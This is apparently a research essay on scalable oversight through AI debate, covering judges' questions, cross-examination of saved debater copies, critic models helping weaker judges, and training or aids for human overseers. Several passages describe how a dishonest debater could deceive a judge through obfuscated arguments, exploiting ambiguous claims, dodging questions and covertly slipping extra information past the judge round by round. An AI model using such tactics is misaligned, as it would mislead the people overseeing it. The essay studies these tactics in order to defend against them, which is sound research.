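The argument for a silent judge is that the opposing debater asks better questions than the judge would. The opponent is usually a copy of the same model, so it has roughly the same information as the other debater. It wins by exposing mistakes, and it can raise points that would not occur to the judge.

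In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave the example of a person asking two AIs where to go on holiday. One suggests a place, and the other points out that the person's passport wouldn't be ready in time. The first replies that paying for a faster passport would still be cheaper than the flight to the other destination. The person may not have thought to ask about passports. Barnes pictures each debater's case as a tree, in which every claim rests on smaller claims. The opponent searches the tree for a flaw and leads the judge to it, so the judge has to check only one small claim.

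Some simple arithmetic shows how little this might leave for the judge's own questions. Let r be the chance that the opponent brings up the decisive evidence, and j the chance that the judge's questions would bring it out if the opponent didn't. The judge's questions then raise the chance that the evidence comes out by

(1 − r) × j

If j is 30%, questions add 30 percentage points in a consultancy, where r is zero, but only 3 points in a debate where the opponent brings up the evidence 90% of the time. Khan and colleagues found no measurable benefit from judges' questions in debate, but they could easily have missed an effect that small. In practice j is probably lower in a debate, because the judge is also likely to have trouble thinking of evidence that a well-informed opponent overlooks.

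### When the opponent is not enough

Barnes told Filan that a debater's win is evidence for its answer only if the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms. In the experiments with stories, debaters with the right answer often missed the passage that would have settled the question.

Even a strong opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this with an "obfuscated argument", in which the opponent can only guess which step is false. If one step in a thousand is false and the opponent picks a step at random for the judge to check, the judge sees a sound step 99.9% of the time. A judge who knows less than the opponent is unlikely to do better by asking questions.

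An opponent can also misread the judge. It might spend all its turns on the passport while the judge is wondering whether the place will be too hot. The honest debater lost in a similar way in the computer science debate that Irving and Askell describe. Only the judge can explain what some words in the request mean. If the person asked for somewhere "quiet", two AIs could argue at length about which town is quieter without knowing whether the person meant few tourists or little traffic.

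The opponent also has no reason to object to something that won't affect who wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this problem mathematically. Suppose two AIs debate whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the one that correctly says it does cites only trials of one company's version. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form a high opinion of that company. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can pass on a little information of this kind in each round without hurting its chances of winning, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that the opponent also look for small discrepancies that persist from round to round, which would limit how much information a debater could pass on this way but not prevent it entirely.

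### Questioning an earlier copy

An opponent's questions don't help much if the other side can dodge them. Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem at OpenAI when they had people who knew physics debate physics problems in front of judges who didn't. Dishonest debaters would pretend not to understand a question, or reply with a question of their own. If they did commit to a claim, they could exploit any ambiguity in it.

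In the Varga debate, for example, debater A might argue in two steps that Varga was hiding. The first step is that she knew about the raider, and the second is that a commander who knows about a raider switches off her beacon. "Knew about the raider" could mean that she had known since the spring that raiders might come, which is true but doesn't explain why she switched off the beacon that night. It could also mean that she knew this ship was coming, which would explain it but is false. A can say it meant the general danger if debater B attacks the first step, and this ship if B attacks the second. B could explain the trick to the judge, but that takes up space, and the judge may not follow.

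Barnes and Christiano's answer, which they published in 2020, was a form of cross-examination. In this example, it would work as follows:

1. The system saves a copy of debater A just after A has made its argument.
2. Before choosing which step to attack, B asks the copy whether "knew about the raider" means that Varga knew this ship was coming.
3. If the copy says yes, B attacks the first step by quoting the radio operator, who told Varga about the ship only the next morning. If the copy says no, B attacks the second step.
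4. If A later switches to the other meaning, B shows the judge both answers.

The copy has the same knowledge as A and the same goal of winning, but it has no information about anything that happened after the system saved it. It can't tell which step B will attack, so it can't tell which meaning will be convenient. B can also put the same question to several copies that can't communicate. If each copy picked one of the two meanings at random, five copies would all agree only one time in 16. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle on one meaning in advance, and B can then attack the step that this meaning makes false.

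This questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge can ignore it until B quotes an answer. But a debater may give vague answers that commit it to nothing. Honest copies may also disagree about an obscure detail that the debater hadn't worked out when the system saved the debater. The judge then has to decide whether the inconsistency matters.

The method is fairly easy to carry out with language models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that you can run several copies of a model, or question the same model after removing the earlier messages from its context. The method is hard to test with human debaters because people can't forget a debate on request. Barnes and Christiano suggested replaying the debate from the disputed point, but this relies on both debaters acting in good faith. They also suggested giving each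 debater a teammate who leaves the room before the debate starts and later answers the same question, though they hadn't tried this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, in theory, cross-examination can keep the number of human judgements the same however long an AI's reasoning is. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In one of their examples, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one for flawed methods. The opponent objects, and the AI has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. Human raters then look at the study, and the AI wins if close to 75% of them agree. The raters don't have to come up with any questions themselves. The proof requires that the AI can spell out its reasoning in steps that a careful person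 could check, which may not be possible for the hardest problems.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of cross-examination helps human judges. Barnes and Christiano found it promising in a few practice debates, but the main work on it since then has been mathematical, including Holland and colleagues' paper from September 2026. The closest experiments don't involve a debate. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model questions another about a claim, looks for inconsistencies and then decides whether the claim is true. The model that answers can see the earlier exchanges, so it is more likely to answer consistently than a saved copy would be. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that reads a model's explanation of an answer and writes yes-or-no questions and the replies the model should give if the explanation is consistent. Both papers show that software can write such questions,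 but neither measures what a person would learn from them.

### A critic for a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) properly tested a simpler kind of help from an opponent, but only with models as judges. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In open consultancy, the strong model defended its own answer. In debate, it still did so, but a second copy of it acted as a critic, which decided whether to agree with the answer and argued for that view. Unlike the judges in the story experiments, these judges could see the whole problem, so they had no hidden text to ask about.

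The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also examined transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked for itself instead of summarising the debaters.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
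|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge or slightly worse, so the judge had little to gain from listening to it. Those judges also checked much less once a critic was present. The pairs that gained were also the most capable overall, and with only five pairs, it's hard to say which of these differences mattered.

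Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In a preliminary test with one of the Qwen models, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy, so the researchers left these questions out of the main experiment.

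*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky and colleagues, gives an example of how the critic helped the judge. The program had to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected a request only if s was below n. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program after tracing the sample inputs and one trivial case, all of which worked. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the total must be at least 5. The judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program. On its own, the judge had only run tests that the program was likely to pass. The critic supplied a better test, as a good question would have done.

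In another case, a critic correctly warned that a program would fail when n was zero. The judge replied that the code handled zero separately, which it didn't, and accepted the program.

A reader who commented on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that macro-F1 can rise without the judge getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, a judge that tosses a coin has a macro-F1 of 50%, while one that randomly accepts nine answers out of ten has a macro-F1 of about 40%. A critic could therefore raise the score just by making a judge that accepts too many answers accept fewer. But that would also make the judge reject more right answers. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers but rejected about the same share of right ones, so the improvement seems to be real.

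The same reader fairly objected that a critic free to choose its own side is more like a grading assistant than an opponent. The experiment provides little evidence about a critic trying to mislead the judge. Human judges may also respond differently from models, as Carro and colleagues found.

### Jurors who can question witnesses

Courts have much longer experience of letting opponents ask the questions. In an American trial, lawyers for each side question the witnesses, and jurors mostly listen. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) cites a survey in which judges allowed jurors to submit questions in only 15% of state trials and 11% of federal ones.

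Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod ran two experiments on letting jurors ask questions. In *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials* (1988), they randomly assigned 67 Wisconsin trials to allow juror questions or not. In *Trial Complexity* (1994), they did the same with 160 trials before 103 judges. Jurors in the second experiment found questions most helpful when the evidence or the law was complicated.

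In the Wisconsin trials, questions eased jurors' doubts about testimony but did not uncover important issues. In *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking*, Heuer and Penrod (1996) similarly concluded from both experiments that questions helped jurors understand the evidence but did not help get to the truth. Together, the two experiments did not show that questions alerted lawyers to issues they needed to develop further, although the Wisconsin experiment had suggested that questions gave lawyers useful feedback on how jurors saw the trial.

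This looks similar to the null result in debate, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Heuer and Penrod relied on questionnaires that jurors, judges and lawyers filled in after the trial. Researchers usually have no answer key for a real trial, so they can't count how many verdicts the questions corrected. Jurors also asked very few questions. The Jury Expert puts the average at 2.3 to 5.1 per trial, or less than one an hour.

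The jurors' questions were often sensible. Diamond and colleagues studied all 829 questions that jurors submitted in 50 civil trials in Arizona, along with videotapes of the jurors' deliberations. Almost half were attempts at what the researchers call cross-checking, which means comparing sources to decide whether a witness or an account is believable. Few jurors seemed to be arguing for a side. In one trial, a juror asked, "How tall is Mr. X?" The question was relevant because an expert had used Mr. X as a stand-in for the plaintiff when reconstructing an accident, and the reconstruction might not apply to someone of a different height.

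Dealing with the questions took about 34 minutes per trial, or 1.5 minutes for every hour. The judge and lawyers spent nearly half of that time privately discussing which questions to allow, a step that a debate between AIs wouldn't need.

The Arizona jurors show that people can think of useful questions even after two professionals have questioned a witness. But many witnesses are not parties to the case, so a juror can sometimes question someone with nothing to gain from the verdict, whereas in an AI debate only the two opponents are there to answer.

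### Courts in which the judge investigates

In the inquisitorial systems common in continental Europe, the judge leads the questioning. Economists have compared this with the adversarial system, in which the parties gather and present the evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and an inquisitorial court that averages all the evidence it collects. Neither court always does better in this model.

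For example, suppose ten witnesses estimate how fast a car was going. Nine say 30 miles per hour and one says 60. If each side calls its most helpful witness, the court hears 30 and 60 and might settle on 45, while an investigating judge who averages all ten gets 33. But the midpoint of the extremes can also be more accurate than the average. If every estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 miles per hour of the true speed, the midpoint between the highest and lowest of ten will typically be off by about 1.2 miles per hour, and the average by about 1.8.

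In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin finds that the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. To see how this can happen, suppose one document would settle a dispute and is equally likely to favour either side. A judge who searches for it finds it half of the time and otherwise guesses, so the judge is right 75% of the time. Now suppose the parties search instead. Side A would find the document 80% of the time and side B 20% of the time, and each shows it only if it helps their case. If neither side produces it, the judge should decide for B, because A would probably have found a document in its own favour. A judge who follows this rule is right 90% of the time.

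That advantage disappears if both sides are equally good at searching, as two copies of the same model would be. The judge would then be right 75% of the time under either procedure.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's idea that the two procedures lead to different decisions when the decisive facts aren't revealed. Their laboratory proceedings sometimes failed to reveal those facts, so even a procedure designed to bring out the truth can leave the decision-maker without it. These experiments concern whole systems of procedure, and an investigating judge does far more than put an occasional question to two debaters, so the results can't show how much one extra question helps.

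### What is left for the judge to ask

When a capable opponent is already looking for errors in an argument, the judge probably shouldn't use many questions to find them. The judge's first job is to say what is still unclear, including what the judge meant by the original question. A comment such as "I don't see why the failing pumps matter if they fail every week" could keep both debaters from wasting a round.

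Judges can also ask about things that neither debater gains by mentioning. Debaters A and B both want the judge to believe that one of their two answers is correct, so neither will volunteer that Varga had some third reason for switching off the beacon. Outside an experiment, both answers could be wrong. A judge might discover this by asking each debater what would have to be true for both answers to be wrong, though two dishonest debaters could deny that it was possible.

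If each side has quoted the most striking passage it could find, the judge has seen the extremes and may have little idea of what is normal for the inquisitor. Asking for a part of the story that neither side chose gives the judge a more typical example.

Finally, the judge may need to ask how to check an objection. A person who can't read code might not be able to judge the critic's claim about trees, but could ask for an input that breaks the program and then run the program on it. The answer would be useful even if the critic was arguing for one side, because the judge could see whether the program failed.

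## Training people to ask better questions

Judges can ask about a third motive, or about a part of the story that neither debater quoted, only if they think to. Training might make that more likely. It could also get people to consider more hypotheses, ask different questions or make better use of the answers. Psychologists have tried all three with number puzzles, questionnaires, a business case and police interviews, but not with people overseeing an AI.

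### Looking for two rules

When Tweney and colleagues (1980) told people attempting Wason's 2-4-6 task to try to prove themselves wrong, they tried different triples but were no better at finding the rule. Teaching people to consider several hypotheses at every step made their results worse. People did better when they had two rules to find, "DAX" and "MED", instead of one. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, give success rates of about 20% for the usual task and over 60% for the version with two rules.

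Someone who thinks DAX means "add two" will expect 1-7-23 to be a MED, and may try it to learn more about MED. When the experimenter replies "DAX", they find out that their first rule was too narrow.

Jonathan Evans suggested that people pay too little attention to anything negative, and that "MED" helps because it is a name rather than a "no". Another explanation was that people benefit from having two complementary rules to find, whatever their labels. Ball and Gale compared these explanations by giving some people the two-rule task with the labels "fits" and "does not fit". Those people did better too, so the second rule seems to matter more than its name.

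An overseer could try the same thing with an AI's program by working out which inputs it handles correctly and which it gets wrong. The method should add more in open conversation than in a debate, where the judge already has two answers to consider. But it may work less well in conversation than in the puzzle, because an assistant's answer could be wrong in many unrelated ways. In the puzzle, every triple is either a DAX or a MED, so each reply gives information about both rules.

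### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Charles Lord and colleagues tested a simpler instruction, "consider the opposite", in two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence on social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

People who are told to be fair may feel that they already are, while "consider the opposite" gives them a specific step to take. Before asking each question, a judge could imagine what the reply would be if the other answer were true, because people tend to forget to consider how likely the same reply would be in that case.

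Considering the opposite helps less when the judge has no particular opposite in mind. Even if people do it when reminded just before a task, they may not do it unprompted a month later, which is what training has to achieve.

### A detective game

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared two kinds of training in a project funded by an American intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video, and 243 completed the session. Both the game and the video covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to gather and interpret evidence in ways that favour the hypothesis you are testing.

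In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions from limited evidence. After each of three levels, they learned about the biases, saw how biased their own decisions had been, and did practice problems with immediate feedback. The video explained the biases and suggested remedies but included no practice.

| | Fall in confirmation bias, straight after | Fall in confirmation bias, two months later | Score for recognising biases, straight after |
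|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 | 59 out of 100 |
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 | 69 out of 100 |

The falls in bias are in standard deviations. Both groups scored about 35 for recognising biases before the training. The video taught people more about the biases, but the game reduced them more, so explaining confirmation bias to judges is probably not enough. Feedback and practice may explain the game's larger effect, although the game also took twice as long.

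Every participant received one of two kinds of training, so some of the improvement could have come from taking the test more than once. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), a review of similar research, describes an experiment in which some people watched a video unrelated to biases. They were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who had played a game.

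Morewedge and colleagues tested six forms of confirmation bias, but the game taught only three of them. One task was to choose questions to find out whether someone is an extravert, as in Snyder and Swann's interviews. Another was to find out whether honey was the reason a cake turned out well, where the best test is to bake it again without honey and change nothing else.

Right after the game, people had improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on both the taught and the untaught forms. Two months later, the improvement was 0.65 on the untaught forms but only 0.24 on the taught ones. The smaller gain on the taught forms is a little discouraging for overseers, since those forms included choosing interview questions. But the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for people's starting scores, so it may not mean much.

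Experienced professionals can benefit from short training. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave about 40 minutes of training to analysts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to master's students in related subjects. The 56 analysts and 116 students who completed both tests became less biased by similar amounts. In the tests, people chose which evidence they would look at to check a rule or a cause, which is fairly close to choosing a question.

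The analysts were less biased than the students throughout, but they still gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions after training. Everyone in this study had the training and took the second test on the same day, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to practice or how long it lasted. People's opinions of how biased they were compared with others had no relation to their scores, so an AI company couldn't rely on the overseers who most need training to ask for it.

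### A later decision about a car race

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the detective game would affect a decision that nobody had connected with it. They offered the game to graduate business students in Paris. The students also worked on a case in one of their ordinary classes, each acting as the head of a motor racing team. They had to choose between racing, which risked an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing, which was certain to cost a lot. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

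One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and on its own it looked inconclusive. Another, with a different scale, showed the temperatures at the races without a failure. Students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold that day. Those who looked only at the failures made much the same mistake as the medical students who never checked how common a rash was in the other disease.

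Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race. Of the 182 who had, 58.8% did. Sellier and colleagues originally said that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the journal's abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now says 19%, which agrees with the two percentages:

1 − 58.8 / 72.2 ≈ 0.19

The difference is about 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 24. At that rate, a school would have to train seven or eight students to change one decision. Most of the trained students still made the wrong decision.

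Students chose their own training sessions, so the keener or more able ones might have trained before the case and the others after it. Among the 94 students who trained within three days of the case, before or after, 48% of those already trained chose to race, compared with 73% of those not yet trained. Adjusting for grades and scores on a reasoning test also made little difference to the main result. These checks make it less likely that the trained students were simply better to begin with, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

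The effect also seemed to last. Among students who had played the game up to 11 days before the case, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had played it about six or seven weeks before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Better reasoning or a habit of saying no

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that had either followed people for at least two weeks after training or tested them on a realistic task in a new setting. They found 12, and only the racing case had used a realistic task in a new setting. They suggest that the students may have learned a "trick", to look for evidence against a hypothesis whenever someone presents one, without becoming less biased in general. They also dismiss the effect as small, because they misread the 19% relative fall in the share of students who chose to race as the share of students who showed the effect.

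Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) have since defended this kind of training in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all*. They respond to Daniel Kahneman's older doubt about whether people can learn to overcome their biases at all, but not to the objection that the training teaches only a trick. A trick might be enough for an overseer, who nearly always has a particular answer to test and needs to remember to look for evidence against it.

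A bigger problem is that the racing case had only one right answer, which was to withdraw. Training that made students more inclined to say no to everything would have produced the same result as training that improved their reasoning. Suppose training made people 13 percentage points more likely to reject any answer from an assistant that is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, they would catch 13 more of the 100 mistakes and reject 117 more of the 900 correct answers.

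The students' written explanations don't settle this. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, which was the decisive fact. They were less confident in their decisions, but this did not explain why fewer of them raced. A second case, in which racing was the right choice, would have shown whether they had become better at telling when to race and when not to.

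The game's lesson is also questionable. The game encouraged players to look for evidence against their hypothesis, for example by asking a supposed extravert questions that test for introversion. But Klayman and Ha showed that a positive test is sometimes much more likely to expose a mistake, and an overseer who had learned always to run negative tests would do worse in those cases. It would be safer to teach people to compare the likely replies under both hypotheses.

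The students had all the evidence in front of them, so the case tested how they used it, not whether they could think of a question. The questionnaires came closer to testing that, but people still mostly chose from a list. People were already much better at choosing a Battleship question than at inventing one, so training that improves their choices may not help them invent questions, which is the harder part of the job.

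### Holding back the evidence

Interviewer training deals with questions more directly. An interviewer who begins with "We have your fingerprints on the safe" tells a guilty suspect what their story needs to explain. A method called the strategic use of evidence tries to avoid this. *Improving professional observers veracity judgments* (Sandham, 2020) describes its two premises, that liars and truth-tellers think differently and that both try to manage how they come across. A guilty person has more reason than an innocent one to leave out incriminating facts.

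Suppose someone has stolen a laptop from an office, and the door's records show that a suspect's card opened it at ten past six. In outline, the interviewer would do the following:

1. Before the interview, think of innocent explanations for the record, such as the suspect having lent the card to someone.
2. Ask the suspect to describe the whole evening, without mentioning the record.
3. Ask about the office and the card among other things, so that the suspect can't tell which detail matters. These questions should also cover the innocent explanations.
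4. Reveal the record and ask the suspect to explain anything that doesn't fit.

The interviewer can learn more by questioning suspects before revealing the record of the visit. Suppose that 70% of guilty suspects leave out the visit if they don't know about the record, as do 10% of innocent ones, who have forgotten it. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, leaving out the visit raises the probability of guilt to 88%, and mentioning it lowers the probability to 25%. If the interviewer reveals the record first, nearly everyone will admit to the visit, so the admission will show very little about who is guilty.

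Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested the method with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed one mock suspect. Of the trainees who had learned the method, 85.4% judged correctly whether their suspect was lying, compared with 56.1% of the others. If the groups were the same size, those rates are 35 and 23 correct out of 41, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 11 to 48 percentage points.

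The training also changed what the suspects said. Hartwig and colleagues found that liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them, so the trained interviewers were drawing out signs of lying as well as spotting them. *Translating theory into practice*, an evaluation of a different course for interviewers, starts from the same idea, that interviewers need questions that make liars and truth-tellers answer differently because the ordinary signs of deceit are faint and unreliable.

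Another experiment had less encouraging results. Five police officers learned three methods, which differed in when they revealed the evidence, and each interviewed 30 mock suspects. When they kept all the evidence until the end, they correctly judged 54% of the liars and 42% of the truth-tellers, about the same as when they revealed it at the start. They did better when they revealed it a piece at a time (67% and 74%). Keeping evidence back may therefore not be enough without the right questions.

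The judges in the story experiments had little evidence to hold back, because nearly everything they knew about the story came from the experts. Overseers in other settings may have more. A person who has run an AI's program and seen it crash on an empty file could ask how the program handles empty files before mentioning the crash. One participant in Bean and colleagues' medical study similarly withheld a symptom to check the chatbot's suggestions.

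A false reply about the empty file would show that the AI's account is unreliable, but not that the AI is lying, since it may have made the same mistake in its explanation as in the program. The method also depends on how guilty people behave when they don't know what the interviewer knows, so researchers would have to check whether AI systems that defend false answers behave the same way.

### How long the improvement lasts

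Interviewing skills can fade without regular feedback. In 2002, Michael Lamb and colleagues reported that investigators who interviewed children about suspected abuse relied less on open questions once they stopped receiving it. The police trainees' scores don't show whether their skills faded, because each trainee conducted only one interview.

Longer courses against bias have had some lasting effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a semester-long college class reduced some biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and that the improvement lasted at least 16 months after the class ended. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, secondary school pupils learned not to see causes where there were none. Six months later, the training still helped them on a task with a different format and subject.

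These courses taught people to reason about evidence, and an exercise that stays the same for years may be easier to remember than a way of questioning someone. Still, a semester-long course is a more realistic model for training professional overseers than an hour-long game.

### Practising on an AI

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment judged many sessions and got regular feedback, which is something like taking a long course. But the researchers did not randomly assign which judges got practice, so we can't tell how much it improved their verdicts.

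Written advice is easier to provide than practice. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment received written advice, but those who only chatted with the model still did worse than the model alone. The experiment had no comparison group without the advice, so this result doesn't show that the advice was useless.

Overseers would also have to apply what they learn to subjects they have never practised on. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain very well, are overconfident about general knowledge. The racing case is more encouraging, because cars have little to do with a missing neighbour. But an overseer trained to look for the missing comparison may still not know what it is. One who knows no chemistry, for example, may be eager to test an AI's claim about a reaction and have no idea what to ask.

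Training people to ask better questions may also help less if the answerer adapts. The graphs in the racing case did not change when students became more sceptical, but an AI company may train its models against the judgements of the people it has taught. If guilty suspects learned to mention the office visit in their first account, so that only 15% left it out, an omission would raise the probability of guilt from 50% to just 60%. Methods that check a reply against the source should last longer than ones that exploit a particular model's weaknesses, such as GPT-4's tendency to give itself away when a judge asked it to summarise the story.

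Learning which questions work is slow even with an answer key. Suppose good questions raise a judge's accuracy from 75% to 85%. The judge would need to learn the right answer after about 250 verdicts with good questions and 250 with ordinary ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Most overseers will never get that much feedback, and on the hardest problems they may get none.

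Trainers who have read the story could speed this up by scoring each question and immediately telling the judge how informative it was. The judge would then learn from every question, even in sessions where a lucky guess led to the right verdict.

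## Aids that suggest or rank questions for the judge

An aid can help at the moment the judge needs a question, whereas training has to take effect before the judge meets a problem. In the simplest aid, a model writes a list of questions and the judge picks one. This draws on Rothe and colleagues' finding that people recognise good questions much better than they invent them. The list could help even if the model's questions are no better on average than the judge's own, because it gives the judge more to choose from.

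The aid works only if its list contains a good question, the judge picks that question, someone answers it, and the judge draws the right conclusion from the answer.

### Suggested questions for online research

Recchia and colleagues came closest to testing this aid in their main experiment, which ran over several weeks. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first gave a probability for each question's two possible answers, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. Participants then searched online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability.

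About half of the participants also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 marked each one as high, medium or low priority and gave a short reason.

| | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With suggested questions | 73% | 71% to 75% |
| Without suggested questions | 74% | 73% to 75% |

The group without suggestions did about one percentage point better, and the interval for the effect of suggestions runs from roughly −3 to +1. The researchers had planned the study to detect a gain of about 8 points, so a gain that large is very unlikely for these 48 questions. The intervals are calculated from the published standard deviations, assuming 53 people in each group. They only account for differences between people, so a different set of questions could give a different result.

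The suggestions may even have done harm. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with suggestions did significantly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The 39 people in the second wave showed no such difference, but by then the researchers had added a $15 bonus for each right answer and told people they could search for longer. The comparison of the two waves was exploratory, so the difference in the first could be due to chance.

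Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, and both groups scored close to that. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. In the longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that these ten also averaged 73%, but with scores ranging from 50% to 90%. The best two outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but the results suggest that seeing the AI's answer may hold back good researchers as well as helping poor ones.

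### Growing more confident in wrong answers

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many counted it as support for the answer when they found nothing that contradicted it. One participant who had found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

A search that finds no contradiction can be weak evidence for an answer. Suppose research turns up a contradiction 30% of the time when the AI is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Someone who starts out 75% confident that the AI is right should rise to 80% after finding no contradiction and drop to 33% after finding one. If people weigh evidence correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers should fall when measured in log odds, the scale that Recchia and colleagues used. Their participants' average confidence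 in wrong answers rose instead. Either people gave too much weight to finding no contradiction, or the web pages they found on these 12 questions were misleading.

The suggested questions did not correct this. People who saw them moved as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as people who did not, and moved less towards its right ones.

### Weak questions and missing answers

Many of GPT-4's suggestions were poor. An expert reviewed the six questions it suggested for each of the 12 problems it had answered wrongly, and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The priority labels were somewhat useful, as 22 of the 43 high-priority questions were judged likely to help, compared with 6 of the other 29.

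Some of GPT-4's suggested questions could not help participants decide between the two options, as one of the Lojban problems shows. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options were identical except that one contained the word *klaku* and the other *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, explaining that it means "cry" and that *krixa* means "scream". Its first two suggestions were to look up the exact meaning of each word, which could settle the matter. The next two were about phrases that appear in both options, so the answers could not favour either one. The fifth was whether a better translation existed outside the options. GPT-4 wrote the last three even though its instructions were to include only questions that could help participants decide.

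People also had to find the answers themselves, in subjects they mostly didn't know. Recchia and colleagues suggest that 20 minutes may not have been enough, and that the suggestions may have distracted people from their own ideas. The null result is therefore good evidence that a list of mostly weak questions doesn't help people who must research the answers alone. It doesn't show whether people can pick the best question from a strong list, or whether a good question would help if they could get a knowledgeable answer to it.

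*Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that writes questions about a claim and searches the web to answer them. Crowdworkers who read these questions and answers before checking the claim were 10% more accurate and took slightly less time. Most of the improvement may have come from the answers rather than the questions, though, and the answers are another thing people can trust too much.

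How much the AI reveals seems to matter here. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025)

 reports that raters who saw an AI's verdict on a sentence, together with its evidence and reasoning, did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. In the same experiments, as *Human-AI Complementarity* also reports, showing only the search results did no harm when the AI was wrong but no good when it was right, perhaps because raters ignored them.

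### How a machine can rank questions

GPT-4's priority labels were only its opinion of which questions mattered. Software can instead calculate each question's expected information gain by simulating the replies. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* does this for a version of Battleship in which a captain looks for four ships on an eight-by-eight board. The captain can shoot at a tile or put a yes-or-no question to a partner who sees the whole board. The ranking works as follows:

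1. The software draws a large sample of boards that fit what the captain has seen so far.
2. A language model proposes up to ten questions.
3. A model turns each question into a short program, and the software runs it on every sampled board to find the probability, p, that the true answer is "yes".
4. The software calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the one with the highest score.
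5. After the reply, it gives more weight to the boards that fit the reply and less to the others.

The formula for the fourth step allows for mistakes by the partner:

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε) × p) − H(ε)

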